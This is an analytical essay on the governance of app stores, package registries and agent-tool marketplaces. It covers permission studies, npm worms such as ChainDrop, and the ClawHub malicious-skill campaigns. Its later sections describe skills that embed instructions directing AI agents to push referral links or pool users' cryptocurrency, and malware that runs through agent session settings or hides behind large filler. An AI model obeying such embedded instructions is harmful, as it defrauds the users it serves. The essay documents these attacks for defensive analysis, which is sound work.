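Google's wording contributed to the misunderstanding. It put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought this permission let an app charge their credit card. Only 35% knew that it let the app make calls.

Five of the 25 people in the laboratory study knew about the warnings and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that such a minority might protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 71% of survey respondents had read before their last download. Reviews could work against an app that asks for too many permissions, but they help less with one that asks for reasonable permissions and then misuses them, because reviewers may never notice.

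### Asking at the time of use

iPhones already asked for some permissions when an app first needed them, and Android adopted this approach in version 6.0, in 2015. Users could now see what they were doing when the request appeared, and could refuse one permission without giving up the app.

Research from just before the change had found a weakness in asking only once. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, and 75% came when nothing showed the user that the app was running. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, while a participant was playing Solitaire.

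At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested something sensitive. Participants would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests. The share was 29% when the app was visible and 43% when it wasn't. Someone who lets an app use their location while the app is on screen may therefore object when it does so in the background, but a single prompt at first use covers both.

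Asking users every time would be impractical, because apps requested the most sensitive permissions about 213 times an hour. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed software that learns when circumstances have changed and asks again only then. Such software would learn from users' preferences, which may be based on mistakes. Wijesekera and colleagues' participants thought the app didn't need more than half of the requests they wanted to block, and they may sometimes have been wrong.

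Google has since made approval less permanent. From Android 11, users can allow an app to use the camera, microphone or location just once, and the system withdraws permissions from apps they no longer use.

### How well the newer prompts work

People also accept most of Android's newer runtime permission prompts. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017) found that participants accepted 84% of requests and said they were comfortable with 90% of those decisions. Claude Code users approve a larger share of their prompts, perhaps because a shell command is harder to understand than a request to use the microphone.

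People don't remember their permission decisions well, though. For two weeks in spring 2022, Prange and colleagues asked participants whether specific apps currently had specific permissions. They were right about 49% of the permissions they had granted and 34% of those they hadn't. For 21% of the granted permissions, they wrongly believed the app had no access.

The same participants often used their control over permissions. Their phones recorded 1,802 permission withdrawals in the two weeks, although Android made some of these withdrawals automatically. The most common reason people gave was that they didn't need the feature, followed by concern about privacy. Most participants were young Europeans who probably knew more about technology than the average user, so other people may manage their permissions less actively.

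*Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox*, a 2026 study of 525 Android users in China, found that concern about privacy didn't predict how many permissions people granted, and that people with better digital skills granted more. In interviews, skilled users said they wanted the features and expected to be able to withdraw access later. Teaching people about permissions may do little to change how they respond to permission requests.

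Most users in *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) believed that they were responsible for granting a permission, and many developers agreed. But Android sorts permissions into groups, and once a user grants one permission, an app update can add others from the same group without asking the user. For example, an app that reads text messages to find login codes could gain the ability to send messages, which can cost the user money.

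*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined 2.2 million apps with more than one version and found that 17% had added a permission in a group they already used. It also confirmed on Android 16 phones that the system grants these additions silently. The 17% is based on the permissions apps declare, so it includes cases where a user had never granted the first permission.

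Google groups permissions to avoid tiring people with prompts, which is a sensible aim. But Akanji and colleagues built a tool that notifies users when an app silently gains a permission, and on one phone it produced 23 notices in 96 days, or about one every four days, which few people would find exhausting.

### What review catches

Apple and Google publish yearly figures on the apps and developers they turn away. The 2025 totals below come from Apple (2026), Google, and iClarified's (2026) summary of Apple's figures.

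| 2025 | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or blocked | More than 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates | More than 1.75 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed | 193,000 | More than 80,000 |

These are the companies' own counts, and they measure different things. Apple rejects apps for breaking any of its guidelines, many of which have nothing to do with security. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* notes that developers may submit the same app several times. Neither company's totals show how many harmful apps got through review.

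Changes in the totals are also hard to interpret. The number of apps Google blocked fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million, and Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports Google's explanation that better defences are discouraging bad actors from trying. That may be right, but the number would also fall if Google were missing more bad apps.

Some harmful apps pass review. In February 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported finding malware called SparkCat in apps on both Google Play and the App Store. One of them, a food delivery app, asked for access to users' photos when they opened its support chat, then searched the photos for the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. The infected apps on Google Play had more than 242,000 downloads.

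People often send pictures to customer support, so a permission prompt at the time of use did little to protect them here. The sandbox worked as designed, but the attackers needed only the photos. Kaspersky couldn't tell whether the developers had added the malware or an attacker had slipped it into their code, so an honest developer may have distributed it.

Some developers get an acceptable app approved and then change what it does. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this kind of bait and switch in 2025, and more recently removed one called Freecash. Google continues to check apps after it publishes them, which matters because an app can change after approval.

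App store operators can also penalize developers who did nothing wrong. Apple received 10,127 appeals from developers whose accounts it had closed, and it restored 499 accounts. The low number of restorations could mean that Apple closed few accounts by mistake or that it rejected valid appeals.

### Verified developers outside Google's store

Android users can also install apps from other stores or directly from websites, which is called sideloading. Google found 27 million malicious apps outside Google Play in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps*. In response, Google requires developers to identify themselves wherever they distribute their apps.

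Under Google's *Android developer verification timeline*, people will be able to install an app on a certified Android device only if a developer with a verified identity has registered it. Certified devices are those that come with Google's own services. Google says it wants to remove the anonymity that protects bad actors. The requirement establishes who made an app but doesn't include a review of what the app does.

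Android's developer verification rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google chose these countries because app scams are common there, often by repeat offenders. The first stage covers seven stores, including Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Xiaomi and other phone makers (Help Net Security, *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement*). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that worldwide expansion begins in January 2027.

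Google (2026) has kept some exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without showing government identification or paying a fee. Users can still install unregistered apps from a computer with a developer tool, or on the phone through an "advanced flow" that includes a 24-hour wait.

The wait is a clever way to protect people who can't judge an app. In a common scam, a caller frightens the victim into installing something immediately. A day's delay gives the victim time to calm down or ask a friend. Identity checks should also make it harder for a banned developer to return, although criminals can use stolen identities or take over an honest developer's account, as they did with Cyberhaven's browser extension.

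Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, objects that people bought Android phones believing they could run any software they liked. Its claim that Google will "irrevocably" block this from 2027 is an exaggeration as long as the advanced flow exists. Its concern about Google's power is stronger, because Google sets both the rule and the terms of the exceptions. Few Android users could avoid those terms by choosing another device. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, estimates that over 95% of Android devices outside China are certified, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

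### The British code of practice

The British government published a voluntary code for app stores in December 2022. Each of its eight principles assigns the main responsibility for carrying it out to the store's operator, the app's developer or the maker of the operating system, and none assigns it to users.

The UK government's *Code of practice for app store operators and app developers (updated)* (2023) asks operators to do the following, among other things:

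- Check the security of every app and update before approving it.
- Make an app unavailable within 48 hours of verifying that it is malicious, and consider reviewing the same developer's other apps.
- Give developers seven days to challenge a removal.
- Tell people who have the app that it is no longer available, and explain how to delete it.
- Look into a vulnerability report if the app's developer doesn't respond to it.

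Developers must make sure an app's main function still works if the user refuses optional permissions. This makes it easier to refuse, because people often grant a permission just to get the app working.

Under this code, a store that receives proof that an app steals private keys has to act, even though the user chose to install it. OpenClaw's maintainers would normally close a similar report about an installed plugin, although they also run a marketplace and could remove the plugin from it. The code does leave users to delete a removed app themselves. It asks operators to tell users how to do this but doesn't require operators to disable the app on users' phones, so anyone who misses the notice may keep using it.

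Operators can ignore the code except where it repeats existing law, and this is its main weakness. When the UK government asked for progress reports in 2023, several operators described obstacles, so the government clarified some provisions, changed the scope of others and allowed nine more months. The government's *App security and privacy interventions* reports broad support in its consultation for exploring how to make the code a legal requirement, though only 59 people and organisations responded.

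### What central control costs

A company that decides which apps people can install can also charge developers to reach those people. For years, Apple and Google took a standard 30% commission on digital sales through their stores, with a 15% rate for many smaller developers. Part of the commission pays for app review and other services, but developers who can't reach customers any other way have little power to negotiate.

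The company that runs an app store may compete with the apps it reviews. In 2019 Apple removed several parental control apps, months after launching its own Screen Time feature. Apple said the apps used a technology, meant for managing company phones, that gave their makers too much access to children's devices. The risk was real, but Apple soon allowed such apps to use the technology under stricter conditions, so it could probably have addressed the risk without removing them.

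Central control also makes it easier for governments to pressure a store's owner into removing an app. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration officers, after the Justice Department demanded it. Apple cited information from law enforcement about risks to officers' safety. iPhone users in the United States could not install the app from any other store.

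### Opening the phone under European law

The European Union's Digital Markets Act limits this power. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms businesses use to reach customers, and its obligations took effect for Apple and Google in March 2024. Gatekeepers must let people install other companies' apps and app stores, but may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the phone. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the act for restricting how developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside the App Store.

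Apple argues that opening the iPhone to other app stores exposes people to malware, fraud and illegal content that its own review would have stopped. It reports blocking 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or open apps from illicit sources. That figure is evidence that pirate stores are a real problem, but it excludes the approved alternative marketplaces that European law requires Apple to allow, so it doesn't measure how safe those are.

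Apple's response to the law also weakens its argument for a single store. In the EU, it checks apps from other marketplaces through notarisation, which uses automated scans and human review to look for malware and serious security problems. Notarisation doesn't apply all of the App Store's rules on content and business. Users therefore keep the sandbox, permission prompts and a basic review when they use other marketplaces. They lose some protection against scams that involve no malicious code, and Apple still decides which apps pass.

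## How package registries are governed

A package registry is an online service that stores and distributes packages, which are code that other programmers can reuse. Apple and Google review apps before publishing them, but package registries mostly don't review packages. Anyone can open an account on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, or PyPI, its counterpart for Python, and publish code without a person approving it first. Many MCP servers reach users this way.

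Most people who install packages are programmers and can read code. That ability helped little in three attacks on npm, though it should make them better able than most people to take responsibility for what they install.

### One command, many authors

A package manager is a program that installs a package along with the packages it depends on, the packages those depend on, and so on. A programmer who asks for one package can easily receive code from hundreds of strangers. Many packages accept a range of versions of their dependencies, so a new installation may include a release published only minutes earlier.

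The popular code checker ESLint uses a package called file-entry-cache. A programmer who installs ESLint also gets file-entry-cache, probably without having heard of it. People who use the programmer's app know even less about what is in it.

For sixteen years, npm's package manager automatically ran any setup scripts in the packages it installed. *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026) explains that honest authors use these scripts for jobs such as compiling code. An attacker could use them to run a program before the programmer had opened any files. Python packages supplied as source code can also run code during installation.

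### event-stream, 2018

Dominic Tarr maintained event-stream, a free npm package for handling streams of data. He handed the project over to a contributor called "right9ctrl", who had made useful improvements and offered to maintain it. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the new maintainer added a malicious dependency, flatmap-stream, on 9 September.

The hidden code targeted Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app. It inserted itself into the app when Copay's developers built a new version, then stole the private keys of customers who held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. The developers at first thought no public version was affected, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

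Someone alerted npm's security team on 26 November, 78 days after the new dependency appeared. The discovery was partly luck. According to Wayne, a software writer, the malicious code used an outdated encryption function, and a programmer noticed the resulting warning. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, by Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, puts event-stream's downloads at about two million a week, though the malicious code did nothing on most of the computers that downloaded it.

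Copay's customers had chosen the wallet but not its dependency on event-stream, and they had no reason to know that npm existed. Copay's developers could have inspected their dependencies, but CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* notes that the files on GitHub looked innocent. The attacker had encrypted the harmful code in the published package and disguised it as test data. It could be decrypted only with Copay's own package description, so a careful programmer at another company could have run the code and seen nothing wrong.

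Wayne argues against looking for a single root cause. That seems right here, because Tarr gave an unpaid job to someone who had done it well, Copay used a popular package, and npm published an update from the package's authorised maintainer.

### The Shai-Hulud worm, 2025

In September 2025 attackers used compromised maintainer accounts to spread Shai-Hulud, a worm that copied itself from one victim to the next. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for npm access tokens, which are stored passwords that let programs publish packages, and used them to publish infected versions of the programmer's own packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reported 195 compromised packages and more than 500 malicious versions, from dozens of maintainer accounts.

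The worm's first infected package appeared on 14 September, and researchers raised the alarm the next day. By then, people who had installed an infected package were unknowingly spreading the worm. Holding each installer responsible for their own choices makes little sense for a worm, because one programmer's mistake puts thousands of others at risk, however careful those others are.

### ChainDrop, 2026

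A descendant of the same worm struck on 4 August 2026. Antipov (2026) called it the largest hacking attack of the year in *Крупнейшая хакерская атака 2026 года*. Likhith (2026) reconstructed the first day of the attack for the security company StepSecurity in *ChainDrop npm Worm*.

Attackers took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained a data-storage package called keyv and several related ones. They added a worm to the source code and announced a new release, which the project's automated system built and published to npm as it would have done for Wray. The attackers published 11 infected packages this way, and the worm used credentials stolen from other victims to infect 433 more.

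| Time on 4 August (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:35 | The infected version of keyv appears on npm |
| 10:17 | Someone posts the first public warning |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing infected releases |
| About 11:15 | npm users who ask for the latest keyv get a safe version again |
| 18:10 | All 11 original packages are safe, but at least two others still offer an infected version |

Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that the affected packages had about two billion downloads a month. That figure measures their normal popularity, not the number of victims, and most downloads that month would have been of safe versions. Likhith found 2,212 infected versions on the first day, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages* gives more than 1,300.

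The attackers did not change keyv's existing code. They added two files and a line that ran one of them during installation. They had also written a test that made the new script look intentional, then deleted the test 21 minutes later. A programmer who compared the two versions line by line might have noticed the script, but people who received keyv through another package had no reason to look.

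People could also get the worm without installing a package. The attackers added settings files to keyv's source code that ran the malware when someone opened the project in VS Code or started a Claude Code session there. Someone who had trusted the keyv folder months earlier could therefore have run the malware after a routine update, much like the maintainer in Immersive Labs' scenario.

| | event-stream | Shai-Hulud | ChainDrop |
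|---|---|---|---|
| Route in | The maintainer handed over the project | Compromised maintainer accounts | A maintainer's hijacked GitHub account |
| Time to detection | 78 days | About a day | 43 minutes |
| Packages affected | event-stream and its planted dependency | 195 | 444 on the first day |

Detection became much faster, but the three attacks weren't equally hard to find. Hundreds of suspicious releases in a morning attract attention, whereas event-stream's attacker made sure the malicious code did nothing on most computers. A patient attacker might still go unnoticed for weeks. StepSecurity's automated monitoring flagged ChainDrop releases within minutes, but npm didn't start removing them for about an hour.

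### Protecting maintainers' accounts

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024), written on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), sets out four levels of security maturity for registries. A registry at level 1 offers two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. At level 2 it requires two-factor login for critical packages, such as the most downloaded 1%, and at level 3 for every maintainer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which helped publish the principles, describes them as voluntary (CISA, 2024). PyPI has required two-factor login from all maintainers since January 2024.

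Two-factor login checks that someone has both proofs, not that they are honest, and right9ctrl could easily have passed it. Attackers can also trick people into typing a phone code into a fake website. At level 2, registries should therefore also support physical security keys and similar methods that resist this.

Automated systems can't confirm a login on a phone, so npm has allowed some tokens to skip two-factor authentication. Microsoft found that ChainDrop tested stolen tokens for this ability. After Shai-Hulud, GitHub, which owns npm, announced tokens that expire after seven days and mandatory two-factor authentication for people publishing from their own computers. In *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), GitHub said that from early August tokens could no longer skip two-factor authentication when changing account settings. They can still skip it when publishing,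 which npm aims to stop in January 2027.

Attackers may also try to reset an account's password. Since June 2026, npm has blocked high-impact accounts from publishing for 72 hours after they change their email address or use a recovery code. GitHub (2026) says this gives the real owner time to respond. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) describes a debate in which one programmer called three days "absurd" because maintainers travel and fall ill. Another had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars, which would have let them reset the password. A delay won't help if the owner no longer receives the warning. Cable and Steindler recommend that registries detect abandoned domains and stop using them for account recovery.

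### Checking where a release came from

With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the registry which automated build system may publish a package. The system gets a temporary token for each release, so a worm has no long-lived password to steal. This closes the main route Shai-Hulud used. However, someone who controls the project's source code can still make the build system publish malware, as ChainDrop's attackers did. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland had made this objection after an attack in March, arguing that trusted publishing checks who published a release but not whether they meant to publish it.

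npm's version also had a flaw. It identified a build system by its project's name instead of its permanent ID number, so an attacker could claim an abandoned name and publish as the old project. In October, researchers found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, though Rojas doesn't report that anyone had attacked them this way. GitHub now cancels such links after 48 hours if nobody has validated them.

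Trusted publishing can also produce signed provenance, a record of which source code and build system produced a release. In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of the popular package axios, and the missing provenance was the clearest warning sign. Two months later, attackers hijacked a project's build system without stealing any maintainer's password. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, says this produced the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance. The first 11 ChainDrop packages also had valid provenance.

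Provenance worked as designed in both cases. It correctly recorded that the malware in keyv came from the package's source code, which helped investigators find the malicious change. But anyone who treated the signature as a safety check would have accepted the release.

Some programmers in the InfoQ debate want authors to sign their packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. If Wray had kept a signing key away from GitHub, a stolen GitHub account wouldn't have been enough to sign the malware. An opponent pointed out that a hijacked build system that holds the key will sign anything, and said Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates arrive later. Neither approach would have helped with event-stream, because the attacker was its authorised maintainer.

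Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, is more promising. The build system submits a release, and a maintainer must approve it with two-factor login before anyone can install it. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can submit releases but not publish them. If Wray's packages had required this approval, the attackers would also have needed access to a maintainer's npm account and second factor.

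The approval is also easier to judge than most permission prompts, because a maintainer can recognize a release they didn't make without understanding every line of code. They might still approve a release that contains an attacker's change alongside their own work, and staged publishing remains optional.

### Delaying and stopping bad releases

On 8 July 2026, npm 12 stopped running packages' setup scripts by default. Programmers can approve the scripts they need, and npm saves these approvals in the project's settings (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). If a programmer ignores the warning about a skipped script, the script doesn't run. The new default would have stopped ChainDrop's setup script in keyv only for programmers who had updated npm in the previous four weeks and hadn't approved the script. Malicious code in the package itself still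 runs when the programmer uses the package.

Waiting periods give researchers and scanners time to inspect a release before most people install it. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits three days by default before proposing a new release, but still proposes security fixes immediately. Programmers can set a similar minimum release age in npm. A three-day wait would have kept users from installing the infected version of keyv, which was the latest version for less than two hours, but it would not have prevented the event-stream compromise, which lasted 78 days.

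One commenter in the InfoQ debate called waiting the "lowest tech solution" and thought a company with GitHub's resources should detect malware instead. But Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reports that in September npm's scanning missed four releases containing a version of the worm that researchers had already documented. Waiting still helps when a scanner needs updating. If everyone waited, there would be fewer victims to notice an attack, but StepSecurity's monitoring flagged ChainDrop without relying on victims' reports.

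PyPI has also stopped maintainers from adding files to older releases, according to Trent. Otherwise, an attacker could get around a waiting period by adding malware to a release that had already passed it.

When someone reports a suspicious project, PyPI's administrators can quarantine it, which prevents anyone from installing or changing it while the administrators investigate. They can restore it if the report was wrong. Quarantine shows only that the administrators took a report seriously, but it lets a small team act before they are certain. Deleting a legitimate package by mistake could break the work of everyone who depends on it.

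| Control | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | The person logging in has a second proof of identity | Whether that person is honest, or someone tricked them |
| Trusted publishing | The approved build system published the release | Whether the maintainer wanted it to |
| Signed provenance | Which source code and build system produced the release | Whether the source code is safe |
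| Staged publishing | A maintainer approved the release | Whether they noticed a harmful change |
| Waiting period | The release has been public for some time | Whether anyone has examined it |
| Quarantine | Administrators found a report credible | Whether the project is malicious |

In October, GitHub began testing a package firewall that combines several of these controls (GitHub, 2026). It sits between the registries and a company's computers and coding agents. It can enforce a waiting period, check for known malware, and check whether a release has weaker provenance than the previous one. The provenance check could have caught the axios attack. The firewall suits coding agents because they often install packages that nobody has looked at. But GitHub offers it only to enterprise cloud customers, so an agent on a home computer doesn't get this protection.

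### Why operators don't guarantee packages

Registry operators have good reasons for not vouching for every package. PyPI hosts more than half a million projects, and the non-profit that runs it, the Python Software Foundation, hired its first full-time PyPI security specialist only in 2023. Reviewing every release by hand would take far more resources than the foundation has and would delay urgent fixes. OpenSSF accepts that registries must balance security against limited resources, and Cable and Steindler call their highest level "aspirational", especially for small registries.

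Registry operators and package maintainers never agreed to guarantee the packages. They give their work away, usually under licences that supply the code "as is", without a warranty. A company that builds a paid product on free packages saves a lot of money, and it seems fair to expect it to do some of the checking. European law now places limited security duties on some organisations that support open-source software.

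This defence is weaker for npm. OpenSSF's *How to Make Programming Language Package Repositories More Secure* (2024) notes that for-profit companies operate some registries, including npm. npm's owner, GitHub, belongs to Microsoft, which has far more money and expertise than the Python Software Foundation. GitHub could reasonably have changed a dangerous default sooner, although it had to consider the many projects that relied on setup scripts.

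Protection remains uneven, and a lack of money doesn't explain why. InfoQ observes that GitHub automatically applied only the moderate changes, while trusted and staged publishing are optional and maintainers have adopted them unevenly. GitHub's July summary of its security work, published a week before the ChainDrop attack, lists 11 changes but doesn't give the number of accounts they protected or attacks they prevented.

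The best evidence of improvement is the speed of removal. In 2018 a malicious dependency stayed on npm for 78 days, but in 2026 npm replaced the infected keyv package in about 100 minutes. Outside researchers deserve much of the credit, and the worm's conspicuous activity made their work easier. Still, the registries made progress by securing publishers and removing bad releases quickly, rather than by asking installers to read more code, even though most installers are programmers who could.

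## How marketplaces for agent tools are governed

Some marketplaces for agent tools are nearly as open as npm, while others list only tools that their operator has approved. OpenClaw's ClawHub stores and distributes skills and plugins from almost anyone with a GitHub account. The official MCP Registry lists MCP servers, but their code stays on npm or another service. Anthropic's directory lists connectors, which are MCP servers that Claude users can add, and OpenAI has a similar directory of apps for ChatGPT.

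### An email server that kept copies

One early attack on users of agent tools required only an npm package, postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark had no part in making the package. The first fifteen versions worked as expected, but in September 2025 the developer added a line that sent a hidden copy of every message to an outside address. The security company Koi discovered the change and reported that the package had about 1,500 downloads a week. The developer then deleted it from npm, but anyone who had already installed the malicious version still had it.

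An agent platform's own protections could not easily have stopped this attack. A permission prompt would have shown the recipient and text that the agent gave the tool, but the server added the hidden copy afterwards. A sandbox would have had to let the server contact Postmark, which delivered the copy along with the original. But a reviewer who compared the new version with the old one could easily have noticed the extra line, so a marketplace that checked updates might have prevented the theft.

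### The ClawHavoc campaign

When ClawHub opened, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill, and almost nobody checked the uploads. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the CERT team at the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. Four days later, seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

Koi exposed the campaign on 1 February. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, and Yomtov checked each finding himself. Koi attributed 335 of these skills to one campaign.

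Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation that told the user to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive that antivirus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month. The skills included 111 cryptocurrency tools and 29 whose names imitated ClawHub's own command-line program. Antiy CERT thinks technically skilled people were good targets because they are used to installing extra components for AI tools.

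Published counts differ because researchers counted different things at different times.

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | The 2,857 skills then listed | 341 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Everything ClawHub had ever listed, including removed packages | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 listed skills | 824 |

Two accounts uploaded 90% of the packages that Antiy CERT counted, so the large total doesn't mean that many people were attacking ClawHub. In Koi's counts, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell from 12% to about 8%.

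Nobody has published a reliable number of victims. Antiy CERT found 60 malicious packages from one account still available after the first clean-up, with 14,285 downloads in total. Some of those downloads may have been automated, and a person who downloaded a skill still had to follow the fake instructions. But the figure leaves out more than 1,100 other packages.

ClawHub removed the skills by hand, according to a GitHub notice dated 3 February. Peter Steinberger added a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub automatically hid any skill that three users reported. Antiy CERT called such measures necessary but far from sufficient. They depend on someone noticing the attack, and three accounts working together could hide an honest competitor's skill.

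### How ClawHub checks a release

ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs, in February. At that stage it published a skill first and scanned it afterwards. OpenClaw's *Publishing* describes a stricter order:

1. ClawHub confirms that the account may publish under the chosen name, then checks the release's description, version and files. Plugin authors must also identify the source repository and the exact version of the source code.
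2. It holds the release as pending, so nobody can find or install it.
3. Automated scanners examine the files and instructions.
4. ClawScan, a reviewer based on a language model, weighs the scanners' findings together with the release's declared permissions and purpose.
5. ClawHub publishes the release with its audit results. It doesn't publish a release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time.

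The scanners include NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for hidden instructions and excessive powers, and A.I.G, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent fixes the problem. Versions of OpenClaw's documentation differ on whether the audit page still shows VirusTotal's results.

According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the main question is whether a tool's name, description and requested powers match what it contains. A skill that publishes blog posts needs access to an account, so ClawScan might mark it "Review" with medium risk without suggesting that it is malicious.

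Users still have to decide whether to install a tool after seeing its scan result. "Review" means reading the findings before installing, and even "Pass" doesn't replace the user's judgement. The page advises people to install only what they "understand and trust". The findings explain why the scanners flagged something, which makes them easier to read than source code, but a non-expert may not know whether a listed risk is acceptable.

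### How much the scanners agree

In May 2026, OpenClaw and NVIDIA compared three scanners on 67,453 skills.

| Scanner | What it mainly looks for | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector | Risky instructions and excessive powers | 32,856 | 48.7% |
| VirusTotal | Known malware in the files | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| ClawHub's static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 4,434 | 6.6% |

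*ClawHub Security Signals* reports that all three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases. For any two scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged were flagged by both. OpenClaw and NVIDIA conclude that the scanners detect different risks and that a marketplace should use several.

The conclusion is reasonable, but part of the disagreement comes from how many skills each tool flagged. SkillSpector flagged six times as many as VirusTotal, so their overlap could not have exceeded 16% even if SkillSpector had flagged everything VirusTotal did. Comparing VirusTotal with static analysis is more informative because they flagged similar numbers of skills, yet they had only 586 in common.

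These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. ClawScan judged 206 skills malicious and 25,504 suspicious, but a language model made nearly all of those decisions, and the published data has no human verdicts to check them against. More than a third of the marketplace was labeled "suspicious", which would have told users little about which skills to avoid. ClawHub has since changed its labels.

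OpenClaw's maintainers have acknowledged that their security checks have limits. In February they said that VirusTotal scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that harmful instructions written in plain language wouldn't match a virus signature. In May OpenClaw listed its scanners, source checks and manual moderation, then added, "None of those is magic." It also warned that users learn to ignore a system that raises the alarm about everything.

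### What got past the checks

Unit 42 searched ClawHub from February to May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them targeted share and currency traders and used the same fake prerequisites as ClawHavoc. One had a "Pass" and the other had no verdict.

A third skill, omnicogg, hid a malicious command at the start of a document and followed it with 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files. Another security company, JFrog, had publicly identified omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub could have prevented those two months of exposure by acting on JFrog's published findings, even without a better scanner.

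The remaining two skills contained no conventional malware. One claimed to compare financial products but told the agent to fetch a list from the author's website and always use its referral links, which earned the author money. The author could change the recommendations at any time without publishing an update. The other told agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token before them at the lowest price.

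OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number in a marketplace of that size, and Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against such threats and owns Koi. The cases predate ClawHub's use of SkillSpector, which might have caught some of them, so they are better evidence of how attackers got around the earlier checks than of how many get through now.

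### Updates, reports and removal on ClawHub

ClawHub checks every new version before releasing it. In February OpenClaw also said that VirusTotal would rescan all active skills daily, which can catch threats that antivirus companies learn about after a skill has passed the first check. Neither check covers text that a skill downloads later, such as that list of financial products or the house-style file in Tidy Minutes.

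Users can report a malicious or misleading tool through its ClawHub page. A researcher with proof that an installed plugin steals keys can therefore report it there, even though OpenClaw's maintainers would close the same report under SECURITY.md. But OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* directs reports of accidental flaws in honest tools to their publishers and says that ClawHub doesn't maintain or patch third-party code. Under the British code for app stores, an operator should step in when a developer ignores such a report, but ClawHub makes no similar promise.

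ClawHub can hide a listing, block downloads and ban a publisher. The measures OpenClaw lists don't include disabling copies that users have already installed, which Google can do with Chrome extensions. Removing a skill from ClawHub also doesn't remove copies elsewhere. The Next Web (2026) reports that in March Tencent launched its own marketplace, SkillHub, with more than 13,000 skills copied from ClawHub. If ClawHub later removes one of these skills, SkillHub's users depend on Tencent to notice and remove it too.

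### The MCP Registry, Anthropic and OpenAI

The MCP Registry mainly checks names, requiring publishers to prove that they control a GitHub account or web domain before listing a server under its name. For a server packaged as a container image, the registry also checks that the image carries a label matching the listing. A stranger therefore couldn't use Postmark's domain to list a fake Postmark server, but could list the same server under their own GitHub name.

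The MCP Registry doesn't scan code. Its documentation leaves that to "the broader ecosystem", which includes package registries and other marketplaces that reuse its listings. Its *Moderation Policy* calls the service "quite permissive" and says maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The registry was still a preview in July 2026. Its maintainers can reasonably limit it to a shared catalogue, as long as someone else checks the code.

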